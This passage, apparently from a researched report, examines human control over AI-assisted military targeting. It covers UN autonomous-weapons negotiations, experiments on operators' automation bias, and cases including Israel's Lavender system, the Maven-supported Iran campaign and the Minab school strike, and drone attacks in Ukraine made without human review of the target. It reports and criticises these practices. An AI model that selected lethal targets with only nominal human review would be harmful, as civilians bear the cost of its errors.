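Support for negotiations had been growing for a year. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument and were "ready to move ahead", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch reports that 76 states supported negotiations by September 2026. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, or about 55% of its members, but a majority isn't enough under the consensus rule.

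JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that at the November review conference, opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. On 21 November the parties instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. They will not decide whether it should be binding until the drafting ends.

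This goes further than another round of discussion because the experts now have to produce a text, but delegates must negotiate it without knowing whether it will be legally binding. A state may accept strict wording in a voluntary document and oppose the same wording in a treaty, so the most important concessions may come at the end. The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

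The American government prefers voluntary norms. In September its delegation asked for more meeting time, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law in practice. The exchanges could produce useful detail, since an armed force may discover that it can't explain its procedures only when it has to explain them to others. But they would depend on states being willing to report their failures.

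Russia maintains that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons and sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. Its delegate argued at the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. He also said that human control is an important part of complying with the law, but that each state should decide its form and methods. If each state decides, it may call almost any arrangement human control, and other states have no agreed standard for disputing it.

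Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one, according to JURIST. Their main argument is that existing law was not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria adds that without common rules, each government will interpret the law in its own way. Switzerland also wants a treaty, but would accept a mixture of binding rules and political commitments.

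The treaty's supporters are right that general rules leave too much open. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, but commanders can't tell from that rule how long an autonomous weapon may search for a target. Supporters could negotiate stricter rules in another forum, but a treaty wouldn't bind states that refused to join it, and these might include the ones with the most advanced weapons. South Africa, which supports a treaty, warned that moving the talks could deepen the divisions. India, which prefers further deliberation, also opposes parallel sets of rules.

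The convention's talks concern weapons, so they leave out most decision-support software, but wider UN discussions can include it. Three days after the Geneva decision, the Security Council held a debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric argued there that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). Her wording is broad enough to cover a headquarters that approves a machine-generated list without checking it, although a debate creates no duties for the people who work there.

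### One operator and one recommendation

An example makes the differences between these texts clearer. Suppose a drone shows its operator a lorry, labels it a rocket launcher and recommends a strike. The drone can attack by itself, but its developers did not intend it to, and the unit's orders require the operator to approve every target.

| Text | Would it cover this drone? | What would the operator have? | What would happen afterwards? |
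|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon without senior review | Certified training, an understandable screen and a way to switch functions off | Relevant personnel could audit the technology and data sources |
| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | Probably, depending on its final definitions | Also monitoring data, a means of ending the operation and manual control | Investigators would have a record of the data and logic, and errors would go into a repository |
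| UN draft, December 2025 | Yes, because of what the drone can do | An understandable screen, training and steps to reduce automation bias | The state would have to investigate possible violations |
| UN report, September 2026 | Yes, on the chair's reading | Control and human judgment, direct or indirect | A person would remain accountable, but the practical details are unsettled |

The Senate draft would help most after a mistake, because investigators could examine why the software chose the lorry. The December draft goes furthest in addressing the operator's weakness, since it calls on states to prevent and reduce automation bias as much as possible. Only the directive was in force as policy when the UN experts began their final year of work, and it binds only American forces.

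If the recommendation came from the ranking tool at headquarters instead, the directive probably wouldn't apply. The UN texts probably wouldn't either, because the tool can't engage targets. The Senate's provisions cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they might apply to the tool, depending on how Congress defines the covered systems.

None of the four texts sets a minimum time for looking at the lorry, requires a second source or specifies how many wrong recommendations an operator should be able to catch. A trained operator with a clear screen could approve the strike after five seconds without obviously breaking any of them. The law of war would still require all feasible steps to verify the target, and whether five seconds met that duty would depend on what else the operator could have checked.

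## How operators respond to machine recommendations

Official texts don't specify how many of a machine's mistakes an operator should catch, but experiments have measured how many people do catch, with widely varying results. Trained sonar operators accepted about a quarter of a machine's false alarms. Volunteers in a simulated drone mission gave up their own judgment most of the time when a robot contradicted them at random. How often people accept a machine's mistakes seems to depend largely on whether they can check its answers themselves.

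### Automation bias and its opposite

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two errors that follow from automation bias. An error of commission means acting on a wrong output, for example by approving a strike on a bakery that the software has labelled a supply depot. An error of omission means failing to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, if the software normally marks schools in red but one school is missing from its database, an operator might see no red on the screen and not check further.

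Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. People searching for threats may also stop once the machine has found one, or assume it has found them all. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, call this "satisfaction of search".

Another mechanism is anchoring, in which the operator starts from the machine's first answer and adjusts too little as other evidence comes in. An operator who reads "rocket launcher" before looking at the picture may see a launcher and dismiss the details that don't fit. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who relied too heavily on automation paid less attention to information that contradicted it.

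People can become less watchful when a machine is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from failing to check an aid when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is understandable, since it's hard to keep checking carefully when many earlier checks have found nothing.

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's good advice in favour of their own worse judgment. False alarms encourage it, and after enough of them operators stop responding to real alarms too, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Obvious mistakes are especially damaging to trust. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, people lost trust in an aid that made errors on easy targets, even though it performed perfectly on hard ones.

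The aim is therefore calibration, which *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* defines as a match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. An operator who always approves or always rejects the machine's recommendations is badly calibrated, although only constant approval endangers the people in the bakery.

### When the machine disagrees

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of the experiments, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or the enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. In most of these ten rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could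 change their answer.

People switched in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. This figure understates how often they yielded to contrary advice, because the advice would have agreed with them in about half of those rounds. If nearly all the switches came in the other half, people yielded to contrary advice about 46% of the time.

Horowitz and Kahn focused on how people's existing knowledge of AI affected their response to its advice. Among those who received AI advice, the predicted chance of switching answers was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. They interpret the peak as beginners' overconfidence. But a switch could be from a wrong answer to a right one, so these figures show how readily people followed advice, not how often it misled them.

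*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming results. Participants saw images of eight places for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol on each image showing whether the place contained enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. They answered, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random. It had told participants that it could make mistakes, and the experimenters had reminded them that errors could kill children.

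In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their decision about killing in 61.9% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 66.7%. After the robot disagreed, the accuracy of their identifications fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. A plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box reduced accuracy almost as much as a talking humanoid did.

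Uncertainty helps explain these reversals. In the first experiment, participants who changed their identification had rated their confidence in it at 49% on average, against 66% for those who kept it. Someone who is half guessing has some reason to listen to a second opinion, but these participants wrongly assumed that the robot's advice was useful, and they had no feedback to correct them. Anchoring can't explain the reversals, because participants had committed to an identification before the robot spoke. Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made the task ambiguous, so their figures apply best to an operator who can't check the evidence.

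### Cadets and serving personnel

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to determine the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and civilians did so in 9.0%. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2% after adjustment for differences such as age and sex.

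Both groups apparently rejected correct advice far more often, in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. These figures are doubtful because only about half of the advice was correct, so they would mean that people turned down nearly nine in ten pieces of good advice. They probably include many trials in which participants had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

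Smith and colleagues tested people closer to the real job, active-duty US personnel formally trained to search sonar images of the sea floor for threats, and analysed results from 36 of them. Software marked possible targets with a dashed circle, and operators accepted or rejected each cue. They accepted 21–27% of the false cues and rejected 17–22% of the correct ones, depending on the session. The cues didn't improve detection. Operators found 79.4% of the main targets with them and 78.7% without. Smith and colleagues could not publish the software's accuracy for security reasons, so it's unclear how much it should have helped.

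An Australian study by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, found no automation bias. Officer cadets played gunners protecting troops 500 metres away. They watched short films of a person holding a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera, with a correct AI label, a wrong one or none. Among 54 cadets, the labels had no significant effect on decisions to shoot. In one set of films, the estimated chance of a correct decision about a uniformed figure with a rifle was 93.7% whether the label was right or wrong.

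The researchers suspected that the films were too clear for anyone to need the labels, so they blurred them and tested 27 more cadets. The labels still had no significant effect, although a sample that small could easily miss a moderate one. Correct labels didn't help much either, and cadets kept misjudging an oddly shaped camera that caused many of the mistakes. Unlike Holbrook's participants in the robot experiment, who had only a fading memory to rely on, these cadets could see the object for themselves, which may explain the different results.

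AI advice can also change how people feel about a decision. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone pilots. Some scenarios had an obvious answer, while in others participants had to weigh a military advantage, and sometimes a danger to allied troops, against a high risk to civilians or infrastructure. They had 4 or 15 seconds to decide, with or without AI advice, and then rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

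Participants in Salatino and colleagues' experiment attacked in 95.8% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 1.8% of those that clearly didn't and 60.3% of the dilemmas. The researchers expected time pressure to change these decisions by making people rely on the AI, but they report that only the type of scenario affected the choice to attack. Participants did feel less responsible with AI advice (an average of 69, against 75 without it) and under the short time limit (71, against 73 under the long one). These differences are small on a 200-point scale. The ratings measure a feeling rather than conduct, and they don't measure the sense of agency, which is the feeling of having caused an outcome oneself. Still, the lower ratings are worrying because operators may later be blamed for a wrong strike.

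### What these experiments cannot show

None of these studies can predict how often operators will approve wrong strikes in a war. The civilians had no military training, and the West Point comparison suggests that their results may overstate how often soldiers follow bad advice. The cadets were mostly in their early twenties and had not yet commanded anyone. Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers.

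A simulation also removes the fear, the commander waiting for an answer and the knowledge that somebody will die. It's hard to say which way this distorts the results. Real stakes might make operators check more carefully, or make them more tempted to let the machine decide. Participants worked alone, whereas a targeting cell has colleagues who can object.

The machines were also unrealistic. In the aircraft experiments, their advice was wrong about half the time, and no armed force would knowingly field a tool that inaccurate. If people become less watchful as a machine improves, they might catch a smaller share of a more accurate machine's errors. The experiments are more reliable for comparing conditions, such as 4 seconds with 15, than for estimating how often operators make mistakes.

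### Patriot and Vincennes

Real cases make up for some of this, although they are few and each has several causes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy Hornet, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" system, which is meant to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An error in an automated decision aid started a series of human and machine failures, and the established practice of favouring the automated settings made those failures more likely.

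Automation bias can come from an organisation as well as from an individual's thinking, a distinction Kahn and colleagues also make. A crew that leaves a system on automatic because its unit always does so is following the organisation's judgment. If procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote them, and retraining the operators won't correct it.

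The crew of the American warship USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favor of their own wrong judgment. If that account is right, leaving the final decision to humans made the outcome worse.

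Both crews were trained professionals, and they needed opposite advice. A general order to be more sceptical of the machine might have saved the Tornado and the Hornet, but it would not have helped the airliner. Crews need to know when to trust a particular output and have some means of checking it.

### A thousand candidates

An example shows how much operators' performance matters. Suppose a tool examines 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are lawful targets. It flags 90 of the lawful targets and 45 other candidates, so two-thirds of its 135 flags are correct. Operators review every flag, and each one they approve leads to a strike.

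| What the operators do | Lawful targets approved | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every flag | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| Catch 20% of the false flags | 90 | 36 | 29% |
| Catch 80% of the false flags | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| Catch 80%, but also reject 20% of the correct flags | 72 | 9 | 11% |

The tool is the same in every row, yet the number of wrong approvals ranges from 9 to 45. A commander who knew only the tool's accuracy would therefore know little about the danger to civilians. If operators accepted false flags at the same rate as the sonar operators, they would make 10 to 12 wrong approvals, but the two jobs are too different for this to be a forecast.

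The last row shows that cautious operators who reject a fifth of the correct flags leave 18 more lawful targets untouched. The enemy can keep using these targets, which may lead to the deaths of troops or of civilians elsewhere.

Reviewing all 135 flags takes 45 minutes at 20 seconds each, and 22.5 hours at ten minutes each. Five operators could finish the slower review in four and a half hours. If the extra time were the whole reason operators caught 80% of the false flags instead of 20%, it would prevent 27 wrong approvals. Preventing each one would take about 48 minutes of one person's work, and few commanders would openly call that too long.

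It is unknown whether the extra time would achieve this. The longest time limit in any of these military experiments was 25 seconds, so they can't show what ten minutes would add. This gap is important because press reports, some of them disputed, describe reviews lasting only seconds in recent wars. A slower review also wouldn't find the ten lawful targets that the tool missed, because they never reach the operators' list.

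### Showing uncertainty and reasons

One remedy is to tell operators how far to trust each output. A general warning does little. In Holbrook's study, a robot's announcement that it was fallible had little effect. More specific information sometimes works. West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told that an adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still in testing. Comparable civilians responded almost equally to both descriptions, so people may need training before they can use such information.

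A system that constantly displays its confidence also gives a busy operator one more thing to read. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes newer systems that adapt to the user. One of them offers a cue only when it detects that a person trusts the machine too much or too little, and in tests this improved trust and the team's performance. Misplaced trust would be hard to detect with a targeting tool, because the right answer may not be clear until after the strike.

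Explanations of AI recommendations have a mixed record. Medicine has the most evidence, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, identifies 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In one of these, which deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations, explanations helped clinicians accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. But three of the 11 also linked reliance on the AI to over-reliance or related biases, particularly when an explanation was very reassuring or time was short. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which similarly found that designs that prompt people to verify an answer work best, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

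An explanation that only supports the recommendation is a form of advocacy, and an experiment on moral advice suggests why operators should see the opposing case at the same time. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months, then chose, on a five-step scale, how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 cadets changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

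Because neither recommendation contained new facts, many cadets were simply moving towards whatever they had heard last. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive, which suggests that some apparent deference to machines is deference to advice of any kind. Tossell and colleagues conclude that a system should present competing values together. Their conclusion supports requiring a ranking tool to show the best evidence against an attack alongside its score.

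### An independent judgment first

Designers can also prevent anchoring by making operators record their own view before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar methods reduced over-reliance. They suggest requiring a period of thought before the AI's advice appears, or showing the advice only on request.

In the study's own results, most participants gave way to the machine even though they had judged first. An early judgment is therefore useful mainly if the organisation acts on it. When operator and machine disagree, the software could log the disagreement, hold fire by default and send the case to a second person who hasn't seen either answer.

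Requiring two people to approve every strike would have a large effect if their mistakes were independent. In the example, suppose each reviewer catches 80% of the false flags and rejects 20% of the correct ones. On average, fewer than two of the 45 false flags would get past both reviewers. But both would approve only about 58 of the 90 lawful targets, and the review would take twice as many hours. In practice, two people looking at the same misleading screen will often make the same mistake, so the second reviewer needs different evidence.

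Operators can rarely carry out a fully independent search. Reviewing each of the 1,000 candidates for ten minutes, before anyone saw the tool's flags, would take 167 hours. Operators could review a random sample this way, which would also reveal some of the targets the tool had missed.

### Planted errors

Testers can plant errors in a tool before it enters service, and supervisors could keep planting them afterwards. There is little direct evidence about planted errors in military work, but the indirect evidence is encouraging. People stay more alert when an aid's accuracy varies. Smith and colleagues also report that searchers give up earlier when targets are rare. Operators may do the same when machine errors are rare, and planting errors would make them more frequent.

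Planted errors could also backfire. If they are crude, operators might decide that the tool is unreliable and reject its correct recommendations, so each planted error would have to resemble a mistake the tool really makes. During live operations, the software would also have to withdraw a planted target as soon as someone approved it, because failing to do so could kill people.

The main advantage of planting errors is that it measures how often operators catch them, but a precise estimate requires many planted errors, which takes time. If operators catch 12 of 15, their estimated success rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 96%. If they catch 120 of 150, the range narrows to about 73–86%. Reviewing 15 planted flags in addition to the 135 real ones would take another two and a half hours at ten minutes each.

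### Training and experience

The West Point results are the best evidence that training helps, since cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. However, Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with civilians from nine countries who had taken the test three years earlier, not with untrained cadets. The cadets also identified more aircraft correctly during practice (77% against 52%), although they still followed wrong advice less often after adjustment for this. Training is a plausible explanation, and a trial that randomly assigned cadets to different courses would test it properly.

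If a little knowledge of AI makes people more willing to follow it, as the curve in the nine-country survey suggests, a one-day introductory course could do harm. However, the survey compared different people at one moment, so it doesn't show how one person changes as they learn more.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced.

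This suggests that operators' training should include wrong recommendations from the tool they will use, with feedback on each one. General lessons about AI and long experience of the job without the tool are poor substitutes.

### Limits on workload

Time pressure makes it harder to catch a machine's mistakes. Salatino and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tatasciore and Loft in which people used automated advice to assign uncrewed vehicles to missions. Participants noticed fewer errors in the advice with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. In a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey, luggage screeners had 4.5 or 9 seconds for each X-ray. The shorter limit hurt their performance with or without an automated aid, so time pressure impairs human judgment even when no machine is involved.

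A minimum review time would therefore probably help, as long as the screen also shows the evidence operators need. A cap on cases per shift addresses a separate danger, fatigue.

Smith and colleagues kept sonar operators awake for about 24 hours and tested them repeatedly. By the last session, operators finished in 73 minutes on average, compared with 103 when they were fresh, and found just as many targets. This is weak evidence against strict limits on operators' hours, because practice may have helped and every late session used the automatic cues, so we cannot tell how tired operators would have done without them.

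Fatigue made the operators' confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they grew more confident in their false alarms. In real operations, commanders use operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy a suspected threat. A unit that sets shift limits by detection rates alone could keep operators at their screens after their confidence ratings have become less reliable.

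## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine

Recent wars provide some evidence about real targeting staffs, although most of it comes from anonymous officers and officials. In Gaza and Iran, people approved targets that software had helped to find or process. In Ukraine, drones have reportedly attacked without anyone reviewing the individual target.

### Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military used two targeting systems in the war that began in October 2023. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Much of what the public knows about these systems comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call.

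The Israeli military openly acknowledges the Gospel. It said in November 2023 that the system extracts intelligence automatically and gives a human researcher a recommendation, and that the aim is for the recommendation to match the researcher's own identification completely. That aim is reasonable if the researcher reaches an independent view, but a researcher who always defers to the system would also match it completely. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that in the 2021 fighting the system produced 100 a day and the military attacked half of them.

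Six officers described the Lavender software for a report that Abraham published in April 2024. They said it scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, using signs such as being in a messaging group with a known militant. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Staff checked a random sample of several hundred names, found the system about 90% accurate, and then received approval to use its lists widely.

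If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. According to the officers, it wrongly marked police and civil-defence workers who communicated in ways similar to militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. The true error rate could be higher, because it depends on who counts as a militant. One source said the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

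One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that it was a man, and called himself a "stamp of approval". This check could catch some errors, since the officers assumed that all fighters were men, but it couldn't reveal that a man was a rescue worker or had a second-hand phone.

The officers also said that the military often attacked marked people at home, using software that signalled when they arrived. They said that in the early weeks the military accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The New York Times separately reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in a strike. Commanders set that limit, and it endangered families even when Lavender had identified the target correctly.

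The Israeli military disputes much of this account. It told The Guardian in April 2024 that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the military's own restrictions, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the civilian harm expected from each strike.

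Both accounts of the check could be true, because the military was describing what its directives require and the officers were describing what they did. The military's denial about prediction is harder to accept. In a 2023 talk that The Guardian later reported, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find new suspects who resembled known ones. He also said that people made the decisions.

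In a 2025 Associated Press report, an Israeli intelligence officer said that the only incriminating item in several people's files was a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals". It was an exam list with at least 1,000 school pupils' names. He caught the mistake, which an analyst who saw only a name and a score could not have done.

In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters made up about 17% of the dead. The military disputed the figures. They can't measure Lavender's accuracy, because they cover every kind of attack and leave out fighters nobody had named.

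### Iran: Maven and 13,000 targets

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Maven Smart System helped the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

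Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior US officials who said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped to choose weapons. Maven also incorporated Claude, Anthropic's language model, whose role is less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Part of this disagreement may be over terminology, since a point of interest can become a target once an analyst confirms it.

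*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) draws on interviews with former military leaders to describe the older procedure used for fixed sites. US Central Command keeps a list of targets that American staff have compiled over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers recheck the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can have software compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Albergotti says the military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets.

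Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence. This is consistent with Albergotti's account, since 48 hours for a list of hundreds of targets may leave only minutes for each. Feldstein also thinks leaders have mistaken speed and scale for military success. By July, Central Command had reportedly told Washington that it had mostly exhausted its list of designated targets in Iran, but the war continued.

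The evidence that Maven makes strikes more precise is weak. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that introducing Maven's AI targeting reduced harm or improved accuracy. A force that attacks more targets can kill more civilians with the same error rate, so the rise in civilian deaths doesn't prove that Maven made targeting less accurate.

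### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, according to an official quoted by Michigan Public (2026).

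The school building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post (2026) also found that the site had separate entrances by early 2016 and a visible play area by 2017. Air Force Times notes that the school had a website and was active on social media. But according to Just Security, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target. In CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, sources briefed on the preliminary findings said that Central Command used the agency's outdated information to create the strike coordinates.

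The armed forces had several chances to notice the mistake:

- An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike and wrote a note about them. Targeting staff missed it, and The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators also blamed systems that did not exchange data.
- A separate surveillance tool picked up the changes, but its findings never reached the targeting database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
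- The platform for developing targets contained warnings that the intelligence was old and needed checking. Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", two sources told CNN, in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.
- Reviewers could have asked for a comparison of old and new satellite images shortly before the strike. It is unclear whether anyone did.

In a July letter, Senator Kaine asked why targeting staff had kept the school on their list when American intelligence had advised taking it off years earlier (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026). If that is accurate, the analyst's note was more than a passing observation.

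Minab differs from the usual examples of automation bias because commanders reportedly overrode a correct warning from their own software. Such warnings may have been so common that commanders stopped treating them as important. The law professor Adil Haque, quoted in Common Dreams, noted that the intelligence on many of the Iranian targets was more than a decade old and called the decision to proceed "inexcusable". A warning attached to a large share of targets does little to single out a school, but it is a good reason to check the whole list before attacking.

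The official inquiry has been slow. In CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), a US official said investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. The official attributed the delay since then to long-standing failures that needed further examination. Other sources told CNN that the Pentagon had not ordered the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage.

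Central Command also allowed only a handful of officers to see what investigators had learned in interviews. That information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran avoid similar mistakes.

In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings from the probe of the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026). At the start of that month, the Trump administration had yet to accept the blame directly, according to the Associated Press (2026). The Pentagon had still not released the findings on 26 November.

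### Whether AI had a part in the strike

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. The New York Times reported that investigators also examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. No official answer is public.

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who gathered the intelligence and compiled the target lists. Later detailed reporting supports their main point. The school was on a human-made list because of a label that predated the wall, and commanders went ahead despite the warnings. In November O'Connor mentioned "an over-reliance on AI" among the reported causes, but did not explain what the AI had done.

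The available evidence therefore points to outdated intelligence and ignored warnings as the causes of the strike. It doesn't establish that AI nominated the school, misidentified it or influenced its approval. Staff probably used Maven at some stage, since it played a role in almost all the strikes, but that wouldn't mean it caused the mistake. The rush for targets is also weak evidence that AI was to blame, since commanders have hurried at the start of many wars without it.

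Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That may be true of a system designed to check old targets. But a surveillance tool and an analyst had already detected the changes. Better detection would have helped only if somebody had updated the database or stopped the strike.

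Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions nobody challenges. AI that merely copies existing military tasks can make the same errors faster, he said. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them.

### The hearing of 16 September 2026

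Minab drew attention in Congress to a wider problem with human approval. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, listed five witnesses from universities, research institutes and human rights organisations in its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports what several of them told the commission.

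Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" because the person making the final decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it caused harm. In Ukraine, she said, AI had cut the time decisions take from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said this speed makes it hard to establish whether a person exercised real judgment before a strike.

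Joseph Chapa, the former Air Force officer who questioned the term "human in the loop", told the commission to look beyond how autonomous a system is. He wanted policymakers to ask whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular place, and whether anyone can audit its decisions. He warned that statistical systems can give very different outputs after a small change in their inputs, and that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a complex one reached a recommendation.

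The witnesses offered expert argument, which does not establish what happened in any one strike. Mysyshyn's point applies most directly to the 20-second review that the Israeli officer described. In the Minab attack, the commanders reportedly chose not to exercise control, although they had the authority to stop the attack and a warning that their information was old.

### Ukraine: attacks with no review of the target

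The opinion article *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two reported cases of drone attacks in Ukraine that had no step for a human to approve the individual target.

In the first, about two years earlier, a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. This was probably the first time autonomous drones had killed people. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the selected area. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in making the drones sound effective, so his description may be exaggerated. If he is right, the only human check was the choice of area. That could be adequate for a field that only enemy soldiers can enter, but it does not protect a soldier there who tries to surrender.

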